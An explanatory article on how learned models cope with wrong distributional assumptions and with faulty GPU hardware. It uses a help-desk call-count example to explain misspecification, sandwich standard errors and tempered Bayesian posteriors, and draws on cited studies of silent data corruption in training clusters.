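# Resilience of learned models when their assumptions or their hardware fail

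## What can fail in a learned model's assumptions and in its hardware?

A learned model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that a computer program sets from data. Spam filters and chatbots are both learned models. Each depends on an assumption about its data, because someone chose the family of functions or probability distributions that the program searches. Each also depends on a machine to do the arithmetic correctly. A model is resilient to the extent that it still performs acceptably when the assumption or the machine fails. Statisticians have worked on wrong assumptions since at least the 1960s, and computer engineers have been building a shared vocabulary for faulty machines since 1980.

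A model can assume the wrong distribution for its data. Suppose a help desk manager predicts the number of calls per hour by fitting a Poisson distribution, the textbook model for counts. A Poisson distribution has a single parameter, its mean, and its variance always equals that mean. If the real calls average 10 an hour but come in bursts, with a variance of 40, the fitted mean will be near 10, but so will the fitted variance, which is only a quarter of the true variance. If the real counts follow a negative binomial distribution (a common model for counts with extra spread), 20 or more calls will arrive in about one hour out of 12. Under the fitted Poisson, this would happen in about one hour out of 290. A manager who keeps enough staff for 19 calls would therefore expect an overload about once in seven forty-hour weeks, but would get about three a week. *Robust Experimental Design via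 Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) includes a similar mistake, a noise distribution with the wrong variance, among its test scenarios.

The second case involves a GPU (graphics processing unit), the chip that does most of the arithmetic for large neural networks. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's production cluster. They ran repeated matrix multiplications on three of these chips and compared the results, bit by bit, with the correct product. One chip got its 32-bit products wrong only when the inputs fell within certain ranges, and the wrong results were off by less than 0.001. The chips' status registers, clock frequencies and temperatures looked like those of healthy hardware. The error counts from the memory's error-correcting code (extra stored bits that let memory detect or correct a few wrong bits) were unrelated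 to the wrong products.

### Training a model and using it

A loss is a number that measures how badly a model's outputs match the data. Training means searching for parameters that give a low loss, and inference means using the trained model on new inputs. Neural networks mostly train in small steps. At each step, the program computes the gradient, which is how fast the loss changes with each parameter, and shifts the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss.

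Large models need many processors at once. In data-parallel training, groups of processors hold copies of the same model and compute gradients on different shares of the data. They combine these gradients before each update so the copies stay identical. The program periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the training state from which the run can restart.

This arrangement lets a hardware problem spread. Each step starts from the state the previous step left, so one wrong value can carry into all the later ones, as *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (2026) points out. Because the processors pool their gradients, a bad number from one chip can also reach every copy of the model.

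### When no setting of the parameters is right

The formal definition of a wrong assumption is short. Let g be the probability distribution that really generates the data, and let p(·;θ) be the distribution that the model gives for the parameter value θ. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, counts a model as correctly specified if some value θ* makes p(·;θ*) the distribution of the data. The model is misspecified if

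g(·) ≠ p(·;θ) for every θ that the model allows.

The help desk's model meets this condition, since no Poisson distribution has a mean of 10 and a variance of 40. Fitting still returns an answer, which with enough data normally settles near the pseudo-true parameter, the value whose distribution is closest to g in Kullback-Leibler divergence (the average log-ratio of the true probability to the model's). Jewson declines to say whether the model or the data is at fault in such cases. An outlier may be a bad record or a sign that the model lacks a component.

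How much a misspecification matters depends on what the user wants from the model. Using the Poisson distribution does no harm if a manager only needs the average number of calls, but a lot if the manager needs the chance of an overload. The definition of well specified is less demanding for classification. Bousquet and Zhivotovskiy (2019), in *Fast classification rates without standard margin assumptions*, call a class of yes-or-no rules well specified if it contains the Bayes classifier, the rule that makes the fewest mistakes of any possible rule. That rule only has to pick the more likely answer in each case.

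Misspecification is easy to confuse with a shortage of data. The textbook way to separate them, which *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) sets out, starts from the risk R, the expected loss on fresh data. Write f̂ for the fitted model, f° for the best model in the class and R* for the lowest risk that any function could reach. Then

R(f̂) − R* = [R(f̂) − R(f°)] + [R(f°) − R*].

The first bracket is the estimation error, which comes from having a finite sample, and the second is the approximation error, which comes from the choice of class. If the best conceivable rule misclassifies 5% of cases, the best rule in the class 12%, and the fitted rule 15%, the estimation error is 3 percentage points and the approximation error is 7.

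More data reduces only the estimation error, because the approximation error does not depend on the number of examples, n. For a class of yes-or-no rules, Bousquet and Zhivotovskiy quote a classical bound on the estimation error that is proportional to √((d + log(1/δ))/n), where d measures the richness of the class and δ is the small probability that the bound fails. Four times the data halves the bound. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) gives an example in which the available functions only approximate the true label probabilities, with a misspecification level κ. The learned classifier's excess error then includes κ as an extra term, and the guarantee covers only target accuracies no finer than κ.

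In practice, misspecification error and sampling error can be hard to tell apart, because a modest misspecification is difficult to detect in a modest sample. *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization* (2025) treats the case where misspecification is about as large as the sampling error, of order 1/√n, as more realistic than one where sampling error has vanished and only misspecification remains.

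Data can also change after training, which is a separate problem. Bousquet and Zhivotovskiy measure risk on the same distribution that produced the training sample, so their approximation error is present from the first day of use. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead uses one distribution for the fitting set and another for deployment, and tracks the gap between their quantiles. A perfectly specified model of last year's calls can fail this year because the customers have changed. Fresh data would repair that model but would not correct a Poisson distribution with the wrong spread.

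Bayesian methods add one more possible culprit, the prior, which is the probability that the analyst gives to each parameter value before seeing the data. A bad prior is usually the milder trouble. Jewson notes that in models with a fixed, finite number of parameters its influence declines as the sample grows, whereas more data generally can't relieve misspecification. (The prior does have to leave the right answer some probability to begin with.)

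### From a defect to a wrong answer

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) provides the standard vocabulary for hardware problems. A fault is a cause, such as a circuit defect or a particle strike. An error is the wrong value or state that the fault produces inside the machine. A failure occurs when the service that reaches the user is wrong. Error in this sense differs from a statistician's estimation error, which occurs even when the hardware works correctly.

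In one of ByteDance's training jobs, a defective GPU computed a remainder wrongly. The remainder should have kept each token number (the code for a fragment of text) within the size of the vocabulary. A few lines later, the program used the bad number to look up a table entry, reached outside the table and crashed. The defect in the chip was the fault, the bad remainder was the error, and the crash was the failure. The error message was misleading because the code at the crash site was correct. Zheng and colleagues report that engineers facing such crashes often spend days or weeks looking for a software bug.

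A fault does not always lead to a failure. Avižienis and colleagues call a fault dormant until some input activates it. A wire stuck at 0 does no harm as long as the correct value on it is 0. An error can also disappear before it causes a failure, for instance when the program overwrites the wrong value before using it.

Hardware faults differ in how long they last. A transient fault occurs once, often because a cosmic ray or another particle hits the chip, and does not damage the circuit. A permanent fault remains. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) attributes permanent faults to manufacturing defects that factory tests missed, latent defects that surface early in a chip's service, and wear. The simplest model of a permanent fault is the stuck-at fault, which fixes a point in the circuit at 0 or 1 regardless of the input. An intermittent fault comes and goes on the same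 device. For example, a signal path may have become slightly too slow, so that wrong values appear only at certain voltages or clock frequencies.

Papers use the term "intermittent fault" differently. Tyagi and colleagues treat intermittent faults as a kind of permanent fault because the defect stays in the chip, while Avižienis and colleagues include transient physical faults under "intermittent". The decision to replace a chip depends on whether the fault is likely to recur in the same device.

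The usual picture of a hardware error is a bit flip, in which one binary digit changes from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. The effect depends on which bit changes. Tyagi and colleagues give the example of 3.141 turning into 3248 when the damage is in the exponent, the part of a stored number that sets its scale. Damage to the digits after the exponent reduces precision only slightly. GPU errors are often more complex than a single flipped bit. Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, simulated stuck-at faults in a detailed circuit model of a data-centre GPU. About half of the corrupted values were zeros, and fewer than 40% of the bit-flip corruptions involved just one bit.

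Tung and colleagues classify the consequences of a fault using definitions from the Open Compute Project, an industry group. A benign fault doesn't affect the program's output. A corrected fault produces a wrong value that the hardware detects and repairs. A detected unrecoverable error is one the hardware reports but can't correct. Silent data corruption (SDC) is a wrong result without any error signal. Tung and colleagues also count hangs, which are runs that take more than twice their normal time. A fail-stop fault visibly halts a device or a program. Their simulation produced about 25,000 cases of SDC and 28,000 detected errors and hangs, so nearly half of the harmful outcomes were silent. Because the simulation introduced the faults deliberately, these figures don't show how often real chips fail.

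Silent data corruption (SDC) goes undetected when it occurs, but it may have obvious effects later. ByteDance's bad remainder was an SDC that ended in a fail-stop crash. Other corruptions never have obvious effects. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) report in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* that SDC during large language model training can behave like harmless numerical noise, but can also sharply increase the loss.

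### Measuring the damage

For wrong assumptions, the measure is the excess loss over the best model in the class, which is the first bracket of the formula above. An excess near zero means that the fitting procedure has done about as well as the class permits. But the best model in a poor class is still poor, so the approximation error is worth reporting too wherever it can be estimated.

The effect of a hardware fault is measured by the loss of performance against a fault-free run. For a trained model, this means running the same inputs with and without the fault and comparing the accuracy. Measuring the effect on training takes more care, because some deviations fade and others last. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses two measures: the largest gap in loss between the faulty and clean runs at any step after the fault begins, and the gap at the final step.

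Two clean runs rarely agree exactly, because adding numbers in a different order changes the rounding. Xia and colleagues therefore repeat the clean run several times and divide each gap between a faulty run and a clean one by the largest corresponding difference among the clean runs. A ratio above one means the gap is larger than any they saw without a fault. For SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, clean runs differed by up to 0.0093 at some step during the run but by no more than 0.00046 at the end. A gap of 0.005 could therefore be ordinary variation mid-run, but at the final step it would be about eleven times the largest difference between clean runs.

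The two yardsticks fit into one sum. If f̃ is the model that comes out of a faulty run, then

R(f̃) − R* = [R(f̃) − R(f̂)] + [R(f̂) − R(f°)] + [R(f°) − R*].

Take the classifier from before, with error rates of 5% for the best conceivable rule, 12% for the best in its class and 15% after clean training, and suppose that a hardware fault pushes it to 16%. A team that compares the result only with its clean run will find a loss of one point and may call the model resilient. The model is eleven points from the best that any rule could do. (The new first bracket can even be negative, if a fault happens to nudge the parameters somewhere better.)

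### Why only one of them has an answer key

Zheng and colleagues diagnose a suspect GPU by comparing its output with that of a healthy one, which can supply the correct value of a computation such as a matrix product. If the software fixes the order of every operation, the same inputs must give the same output down to the last bit, so any difference between the two GPUs points to the hardware.

Repeating a calculation also helps, though how much depends on the fault. A transient fault is unlikely to affect two runs in the same way, so Xia and colleagues run a vulnerable part of the calculation twice and treat a mismatch as a sign of an error. Altenbernd and colleagues found that recomputing the latest training step after a suspicious update effectively limits the harm in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. A chip with a permanent fault may well produce the same error again, so the second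 run has to use another device. Intermittent faults are harder to detect by repetition. Some of ByteDance's defective GPUs went wrong in every replay of the workload that had exposed them, and others in as few as one in 100 million, so a clean repeat is weak evidence that a chip is sound.

None of this works for the help desk, because a second computer will fit the same Poisson distribution to the same call log and return the same mean with the same wrong spread. The manager can easily see from the log that the model is wrong, since the calls have a variance of 40 and the fitted model has a variance of 10, but can't read the true distribution from it. More calls of the same kind only make the estimate of the best Poisson mean more precise. The manager has to think of another class of models, perhaps the negative binomial, and that class may be wrong in some subtler way. Jewson cautions that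 nobody can rule out misspecification even in some very complex models.

A wrong model class is a reproducible design mistake, so every identical copy of the model contains it. Avižienis and colleagues explain that identical copies of a machine protect well against physical faults, assuming hardware components fail independently, but not against reproducible design mistakes. The remedy for those is a second design that does the same job in a different way.

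## What does a fitting procedure learn when none of its models is true?

Maximum likelihood, the most common way to fit a probability model, picks the parameter value that gives the observed data the highest probability. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, White (1982) asked whether, when the model is wrong, this estimate still converges as the data grow, whether its limit means anything, and whether the data can reveal the problem. White credits Berk and Huber with first studying the convergence question, independently of each other. Berk took a Bayesian approach, and Huber, in 1967, gave general conditions under which the estimate converges to a well-defined limit.

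### Why the estimate goes to the closest model

Suppose the help desk has a quiet night shift, where the number of calls an hour has a true mean of 4 and variance of 12. The manager logs 100 independent hours and again fits a Poisson distribution with mean θ.

Maximum likelihood maximises the average log-probability of the data,

(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ;θ).

By the law of large numbers, this average approaches E[log p(X;θ)] as n grows, where the expectation E is over g, the true distribution of the calls. The KL divergence from g to the model is

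KL(θ) = E[log g(X)] − E[log p(X;θ)].

The first term doesn't contain θ. Whatever value maximises the expected log-probability therefore also minimises the divergence, and that value is the pseudo-true parameter, θ*. (For the estimate itself to converge to θ*, the average has to approach its limit across the whole range of θ at once, and the limit needs a single clear maximum.)

For the Poisson distribution, log p(x;θ) = x log θ − θ − log x!. Its expected value on the night shift is 4 log θ − θ plus a constant, and the slope, 4/θ − 1, is zero at θ = 4. The calculation doesn't use the variance of 12. So the fitted mean converges to the true mean, even though the fitted distribution is wrong.

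If the night calls follow a negative binomial distribution, the divergence is about 0.55 at θ = 3, 0.40 at θ = 4 and 0.51 at θ = 5. More data will bring the estimate closer to 4 but can't reduce the divergence below 0.40.

Much of machine learning fits models in this way. The usual loss for classifiers and language models is cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability of the correct label or next token, so minimising it is equivalent to maximising likelihood. The argument about the closest model therefore applies here too, but the standard errors below are harder to apply because they require a single best parameter value, and in a large neural network many parameter settings compute the same function.

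### The sandwich variance

The manager also wants to know how far the estimate is likely to be from 4. Geyer (2003), in *5601 Notes*, derives the answer from two quantities. Let s(x;θ) be the gradient of log p(x;θ) for one observation. Then define, at θ*,

A = −E[s′(X;θ*)], the expected curvature of the negative log-likelihood, and

B = Var[s(X;θ*)], the variance of its gradient.

At the estimate θ̂, the gradients of the sample add up to zero, because θ̂ is a maximum. A straight-line approximation around θ* turns this condition into

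0 ≈ (1/n) Σ s(xᵢ;θ*) − A(θ̂ − θ*),

which rearranges to

θ̂ − θ* ≈ A⁻¹ · (1/n) Σ s(xᵢ;θ*).

The average gradient on the right has mean zero, since θ* maximises the expected log-probability, and it has variance B/n. Multiplying a random quantity by A⁻¹ multiplies its variance by A⁻¹ on both sides, so

Var(θ̂) ≈ A⁻¹BA⁻¹/n.

This is called the sandwich variance because, as Geyer explains, B is like a piece of ham between two slices of bread. With several parameters, A and B become matrices and the formula has the same form.

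On the night shift, the gradient is x/θ − 1. Its variance at θ = 4 is B = 12/16 = 0.75. The curvature is x/θ², with expected value A = 4/16 = 0.25. The sandwich variance is 0.75/(0.25² × 100) = 0.12, so the standard error is 0.346.

Most software would instead report a standard error of 0.20 by default, because it assumes the model is correct. Under that assumption, A and B are equal, the sandwich reduces to A⁻¹/n, and the standard error is √0.04 = 0.20. The manager's nominal 95% interval, built from this figure, extends 0.39 on either side of the estimate when it should extend 0.68, so it covers the true mean only about 74% of the time.

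The reason that A equals B under a correct model is that probabilities add up to one whatever the value of θ. Start from ∫ p(x;θ) dx = 1 (a sum, for counts) and differentiate both sides. Since the derivative of p is s·p, this gives ∫ s·p dx = 0. Differentiating again gives

∫ s′·p dx + ∫ s²·p dx = 0.

If the data come from p, the first integral is −A and the second is B, so A and B are equal. If the data come from some other distribution g, A and B are averages weighted by g, while the identity still uses p as the weight, so A and B can differ. For the Poisson model, A is 1/θ* and B is the true variance divided by θ*², so they are equal only if the true variance equals the mean.

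The manager doesn't know g, but can estimate A and B by averaging the curvature and the squared gradient over the sample at θ̂. In this example, the result is the sample variance of the counts divided by n. This is the usual formula for the uncertainty of a mean, and it doesn't rely on the Poisson model.

The estimated sandwich relies on a large-sample approximation, and Geyer points out that the theorem gives no way to tell whether a particular n is large enough. For regression, the economists Imbens and Kolesar recommend routinely using Bell and McCaffrey's adjustment, which replaces the usual multiplier of 1.96 with a larger one from a t distribution.

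The formula also assumes independent observations. Suppose the 100 hours come from 20 nights of five hours each, and counts from the same night have a correlation of 0.3. The true standard error then rises to 0.51, and an interval based on 0.346 covers the mean about 81% of the time. The usual fix is to sum the gradients within each night before estimating B, which works if the nights are independent of each other and there are enough of them.

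### Does the closest model answer the question?

The night shift's θ* is the right target for a manager who only wants the mean number of calls. This also holds when the mean depends on other variables, such as the day of the week. A Poisson regression that models this dependence correctly will converge to the correct coefficients even if it gets the spread around the mean wrong, because its expected gradient depends on the data only through the mean. White's later book (1994) gives general conditions under which a misspecified model still estimates a quantity of interest consistently.

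Only some models have this property. If the manager instead fitted a Laplace distribution, a symmetrical curve with a sharp peak, maximum likelihood would estimate the median, which is 3 for negative binomial calls with this mean and variance. The two fits therefore give different values for the centre of the data.

The Poisson fit gives the wrong frequency for idle hours as well as for overloads. Under the negative binomial, about one hour in nine has no calls, compared with one in 55 under a Poisson distribution with mean 4. A better standard error for the mean would not correct these frequencies.

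A wrong functional form does more damage. Suppose the average number of calls grows as the square of x, the number of customers in thousands, and an analyst fits a straight line by least squares (maximum likelihood for a model with normal, equally spread errors). The best line has a slope of 1 if the customer numbers in the data are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a slope of 2 if they are spread evenly between 0 and 2. At x = 3, where the true average is 9, the first line predicts 2.8 calls and the second 5.3. The pseudo-true slope depends partly on which offices the analyst sampled, though the sandwich estimator will give a sound interval for it in either case.

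### The dispute over the target

The statistician David Freedman makes a well-known objection to the sandwich in *On the So-Called "Huber Sandwich Estimator" and "Robust Standard Errors"* (2012). If the model is nearly correct, the usual standard errors are nearly correct too, and the sandwich adds little. If the model is seriously wrong, the sandwich may repair the variance, but the parameter being estimated has probably lost its meaning. Econometricians who work on these methods concede the point. Müller (2013), quoted in *True and Pseudo-True Parameters* (Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson, 2026), says that the pseudo-true parameter has to remain the object of interest if the inference is to make sense. White had already acknowledged in his abstract that the estimator "may or may not be consistent for particular parameters of interest".

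One reply is that Freedman's two cases leave out the night shift, where the model gets the variance wrong by a factor of three and the usual interval fails, but the target is still what the manager wanted. The sandwich is useful when an analyst can defend the part of the model that defines the target but doubts the rest. King and Roberts (2014) similarly argue that robust standard errors can fix only one specific part of the estimation. They treat a large gap between the robust and the usual standard error as a sign of a problem to investigate.

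Another reply is to give up on finding the true parameter and seek only a good approximation. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, reviewing White's book, describes its weaker notion of consistency as requiring only that the estimate converge to the best approximation to the truth. This standard is reasonable for forecasting if KL divergence is a fair measure of a forecast's quality and the future resembles the data, but it is less satisfactory for learning what a drug does.

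In *A debate about robust standard errors* (2017), Andrew Gelman says he would rather model unequal variances and clusters of related observations directly, to the extent that they matter for the question. The night manager could do this by fitting a negative binomial model, which gives the same mean, a standard error near 0.346 and a much better estimate of idle hours. But the manager then relies on the negative binomial's shape, which may also be wrong. The sandwich standard error requires fewer assumptions if the manager only needs the mean.

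### When is it rational to act on the pseudo-true value?

Andrews and colleagues frame the objection as a decision problem. They consider someone who cares about a true quantity that has meaning outside the model, such as the average effect of a treatment, and ask when this person should act as if that quantity equalled the pseudo-true value. They first assume that the distribution of the data is known exactly, which removes sampling noise.

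Their setting is linear minimum distance, not maximum likelihood, so the results apply to the night shift only by analogy. The model consists of k equations in p unknowns, with k larger than p. At the true θ, the equations miss by

η = Y − Xθ,

where Y and X come from the data and η would be zero if the model were right. The pseudo-true value θ_W minimises the weighted sum of squared misses, and J is the minimum.

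Suppose three methods of measuring one effect, each with unlimited data, give 2, 4 and 6. With equal weights, θ_W is their average, 4, and J = 4 + 0 + 4 = 8. Disagreement among the methods raises J without moving the average. If all three methods also share an error that makes each result too high by 2, the true effect is 2, but J is still 8. Andrews and colleagues split every misspecification into a detectable part, like the disagreement, and an undetectable part, like the shared error. Only the undetectable part moves θ_W away from the true effect.

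A Bayesian analyst in this setting needs a prior for η as well as for θ. Andrews and colleagues find conditions under which the posterior, the analyst's probabilities after seeing the data, concentrates on θ_W. The prior must treat misses of the same weighted size as equally likely in every direction. It must also have thin tails, as a normal distribution does, so that very large misses are extremely improbable, and the expected size of the misses must shrink towards zero. The posterior then concentrates on θ_W even when J is large, so the analyst still believes the misspecification is as small as possible after the data have shown that the model is badly wrong.

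Andrews and colleagues consider this a weak justification, since negligible misspecification is implausible in many economic applications. The result is also sensitive to the choice of prior. Suppose the analyst mixes the prior with a second one that allows misses of any size, and gives the second a weight of one in a million. If J is above zero, then as the first prior's expected misses shrink, the posterior approaches the one the second prior alone would give, because the data in effect rule out the first. Heavy tails in the prior can also keep the posterior from concentrating. With a t-distributed prior for the misses, the posterior stays spread out, and more so when J is larger.

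They offer an interval for the true quantity instead:

θ_W ± t · √(J/(k − p)) · σ.

Here σ depends on X and the weights, and t is the critical value of a t distribution with k − p degrees of freedom. For the results 2, 4 and 6, k − p is 2, σ is 0.577 and t is 4.30 for 95% coverage, so the interval runs from about −1 to 9. If the methods had given 3.9, 4.0 and 4.1, the interval would run from 3.75 to 4.25. The analyst doesn't have to set a limit on the size of the misspecification.

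The obvious alternative is to assume such a limit, but this oddly gives a narrower range when the methods disagree. If the analyst assumes that the overall miss, the square root of the sum of squares, is at most 3, the conflicting results give 4 ± 0.58 and the close ones give 4 ± 1.73. The disagreement accounts for most of the allowed miss, which leaves little room for a shared error.

The new interval's 95% coverage is an average over the prior, calculated before seeing the data, and is not guaranteed for any particular truth. It also depends heavily on the assumption that misses are equally likely in every direction. If three methods all used the same faulty survey, their estimates would agree closely, and the interval would be narrow and in the wrong place. Andrews and colleagues accept that the weights must reflect the researcher's beliefs about which kinds of misspecification are likely.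 The interval seems most useful when the equations have separate sources of error.

### How misfit shows up, and when it doesn't

White's information-matrix test estimates A and B from the sample and checks whether they differ by more than chance would explain. For the Poisson model, this means checking whether the sample variance divided by the sample mean is close to 1. With 100 counts from a true Poisson distribution, the ratio has a standard deviation of about 0.14. The night shift's ratio should be around 3, which is about 14 standard deviations above 1.

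The test would probably miss a milder departure. If the true variance were 4.4 instead of 12, the ratio would be 1.1, less than one standard deviation from 1. The interval for the mean would still cover the true value about 94% of the time, so the error would do little harm. In very large samples, however, the test can reject a model whose intervals are nearly perfect. With a million counts, a ratio of 1.01 is about seven standard deviations from 1. A rejection indicates that the model is wrong, which the manager may have assumed anyway, but doesn't measure how much the error matters.

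Some misspecifications leave A and B equal, and the test can't detect these however much data there is. For example, a desk that gets exactly 2 calls in half of its hours and exactly 6 in the other half has a mean of 4 and a variance of 4, so the ratio is 1 even though the distribution of calls is far from Poisson. The test can also miss dependence between hours, because it compares A and B one observation at a time.

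A histogram of the counts would expose the desk with only 2s and 6s immediately. Residuals, the differences between the observed and fitted values, are similarly good at showing a wrong functional form. In the straight-line example with x between 0 and 1, the average residual is positive at both ends of the range and negative in the middle, and a plot against x makes the curve easy to see if the noise is not too large. (Bayesian predictive checks follow a related idea, comparing the real data with data simulated from the fitted model.)

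Residuals are less helpful for detecting a variable that the analyst left out. Suppose offices with more customers also have older equipment, and both increase the number of calls. A regression on customers alone will attribute part of the equipment's effect to customers. If the equipment's age rises steadily with the number of customers, the residuals can look normal because the fitted slope already includes the equipment's effect. The error shared by the three measuring methods was hidden in a similar way.

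The remaining check compares models on data that neither was fitted to. The average log-probability on held-out data estimates E[log p(X;θ)], so the difference between two models' averages estimates the difference between their KL divergences from g. On the night shift, the correct negative binomial would beat the Poisson by about 0.40 in log-probability per count, or 40 over 100 new hours, which is overwhelming evidence in its favor.

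But the score doesn't show how far the better model is from the truth, because the term E[log g(X)] is unknown, so a model can win the comparison and still be bad. The ranking also depends on which score is used. If the manager used squared error, the two models would tie, since both predict 4 calls for every hour. Fresh data from the same source also have the same flaws. If a few corrupt records keep arriving at the same rate, the fit treats them as part of g, and a model that reproduces them will score better on held-out data.

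## Why can Bayesian updating become confident in a wrong answer, and how is it repaired?

The night manager can also fit the Poisson model with Bayes' rule, which gives a probability to every value of θ instead of picking one. The rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, the probability of the data under each θ, and rescales the result so that it adds up to one:

π(θ|x) ∝ π(θ) · p(x₁;θ) · … · p(xₙ;θ).

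Suppose the 100 hours contain 400 calls and the prior is nearly flat. The Poisson likelihood is then proportional to θ⁴⁰⁰e^(−100θ), and the posterior has a mean of about 4 and a standard deviation of about 0.20. The likelihood depends only on the number of hours and the total number of calls, so the posterior is the same whether the calls came evenly or in bursts. The manager's 95% credible interval, the range that holds 95% of the posterior probability, runs from about 3.6 to 4.4. Intervals computed this way cover the true mean only about 74% of the time, as do the default intervals from maximum likelihood.

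### Right centre, wrong width

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that, under certain conditions, the posterior of a wrong model concentrates on a particular set of parameter values as the data grow. The posterior settles on a single value if the set contains only one, but may not settle if it contains several.

*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) illustrates the second case with a fair coin. The analyst allows only two possibilities, a 20% or an 80% chance of heads, and starts with equal probabilities for them. Both are equally far from the truth in KL divergence. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 80% by four, and each tail divides them by four. In 10,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 100. A difference of only 10 gives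 odds of about a million to one, and about 93% of such experiments will produce a difference at least that large. Chance determines which of the two equally bad answers the tosses favour, and the analyst will nearly always be almost certain of it.

When a single parameter value is closest, Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, give the posterior's limiting shape. It approaches a normal distribution centred on the maximum likelihood estimate θ̂, with variance

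A⁻¹/n,

where A is the expected curvature from the sandwich formula. But the estimate itself varies from sample to sample with variance A⁻¹BA⁻¹/n. The posterior is centred in the right place for learning θ*, but its width ignores B, the variability of the gradient.

The paper's example is a normal model with an unknown mean and an assumed variance of 1. If the true variance is σ², the 95% credible interval extends 1.96/√n on either side of the estimate when it should extend 1.96σ/√n. With σ = 2, the interval covers the true mean 67% of the time, and with σ = 0.5, more than 99.9% of the time. A larger sample shrinks both widths at the same rate, so the coverage doesn't improve.

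Kleijn and van der Vaart require a fairly smooth model, enough prior probability near θ*, and data that can distinguish θ* from distant values. *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors* (Brunel, 2026) drops the usual smoothness conditions when the log-likelihood and the log of the prior are both concave in the parameter.

### A regression that becomes too complicated

With many possible models, the posterior can also take a very long time to concentrate on the best one. Grünwald and van Ommen show this with a regression in which a fair coin decides how each data point is generated. On heads, x is uniform between −1 and 1, and y is normal noise around zero. On tails, x and y are both exactly zero. The analyst fits polynomials of degree up to 50 and assumes the noise has the same variance everywhere. The right curve is the flat line y = 0, which even the simplest model contains,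 so the only wrong assumption is the constant variance. With 100 points, standard Bayes still returns a wavy curve.

Grünwald and van Ommen's main experiment uses 50 independent input variables, of which only four affect y, and again sets about half of the data points to zero. Up to 100 observations, the squared error of the Bayesian predictions, averaged over the sequence, was about three times the lowest achievable. The posterior put most of its probability on models with too many variables before it recovered. Recovery took longer with 100 candidate variables than with 50. When they generated data with constant noise instead, standard Bayes did very well with either number of variables.

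This happens because Bayesian prediction averages over models, and an average of models can lie outside the class. For example, neither coin model gives heads the correct 50% chance, but an equal mixture of the two does. In the polynomial regression, each model has a single noise level, but a mixture of wavy curves can imitate two noise levels. Curves with a zero intercept all pass through the origin and spread out elsewhere. If their noise level is also low, their mixture predicts little variation in y at x = 0 and more away from it, as in the data.

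Bayes' rule rewards such a mixture because it scores predictions by log-probability. A bound due to Barron limits how much worse the Bayesian predictions can do, in total log-loss, than the best single model. In these experiments the allowance after n observations is about 3 log n plus a constant, or roughly 14 plus a constant after 100. For a single normal model with noise variance σ²,

expected log-loss = (expected squared error)/(2σ²) + ½ log(2πσ²),

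so a single model with nearly the lowest log-loss also has nearly the lowest squared error. The equation doesn't hold for mixtures. A mixture can have an excellent log-loss while its average curve, which the analyst uses to predict y, is poor.

Grünwald and van Ommen say they deliberately chose a nasty example, and they leave open how often real data behave like this. The problem was smaller but still present when the easy points had some noise too. Other priors mostly didn't help, and neither did switching to AIC or BIC, two standard criteria that penalise complexity. Giving the data less weight in the update did help.

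### Bayes' rule as an optimisation

Changing the weight of the data looks like a violation of Bayes' rule. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, provide a justification that doesn't assume the model is true. Let q be any probability distribution over θ, and let ℓ(x,θ) be the loss of the value θ on the data. They choose the q that minimises

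E_q[ℓ(x,θ)] + KL(q‖π).

The first term is small if q favours values that fit the data, and the second is small if q stays close to the prior π. To find the minimum, write both terms as one integral,

∫ q(θ) log{ q(θ) / (π(θ)e^(−ℓ(x,θ))) } dθ.

If Z is the integral of π(θ)e^(−ℓ(x,θ)), this equals the KL divergence from q to π(θ)e^(−ℓ(x,θ))/Z, minus log Z. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best q is

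q(θ) = π(θ)e^(−ℓ(x,θ))/Z.

When the loss is the negative log-likelihood, e^(−ℓ) is the likelihood and the result is Bayes' rule.

Bissiri and colleagues require the update to be coherent, meaning that an analyst who updates on Monday's data and then on Tuesday's should reach the same posterior as one who uses both days' data at once. They chose the KL divergence as the penalty because they prove that this requirement leads to it. Jewson adds that the posterior remains valid under a wrong model only for someone who accepts the criterion as a good measure of a posterior. The derivation doesn't resolve the objection that the closest parameter may not be worth knowing.

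The formula suggests two repairs, since the analyst can change the weight of the loss relative to the prior or choose a different loss.

### Raising the likelihood to a power

Multiplying the negative log-likelihood by a constant w gives

π_w(θ|x) ∝ π(θ) · p(x;θ)^w.

The constant w is called the learning rate of the posterior, although it is unrelated to the step size in training. Setting w = 1 gives standard Bayes, and w = 0 leaves the prior unchanged. A value below 1 flattens the likelihood and widens the posterior.

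In large samples, the power multiplies the curvature by w, so the posterior variance becomes 1/(nwA) for a single parameter. Setting this equal to the sandwich variance, B/(nA²), gives

w = A/B.

On the night shift, A is 0.25 and B is 0.75, so w is 1/3. The likelihood θ⁴⁰⁰e^(−100θ) becomes approximately θ¹³³e^(−33θ), as if the manager had logged 133 calls in 33 hours. The posterior standard deviation rises from 0.20 to 0.346, and the 95% interval covers the true mean about 95% of the time.

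The repair doesn't improve the Poisson distribution itself. If the manager averages over the posterior to predict how often an hour is idle, the prediction is one hour in 54 with w = 1 and one in 51 with w = 1/3, but the true frequency is one in nine.

### Choosing the power

In a realistic model, A and B may be hard to calculate. *Learning Rate Selection for Generalized Posteriors via Infinitesimal-Jackknife Variance Matching* (Tanaka, 2026) estimates the right power from posterior samples. The analyst first fits the posterior with a starting power w and records the variance U of the quantity of interest. For each observation, the same samples show how much the posterior mean would move if that observation counted slightly more. Subtracting the average from these sensitivities, then squaring and adding them, gives W, an estimate of how much the posterior mean varies between data sets. The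 new power is w times U/W, and a second fit with this power gives the final posterior.

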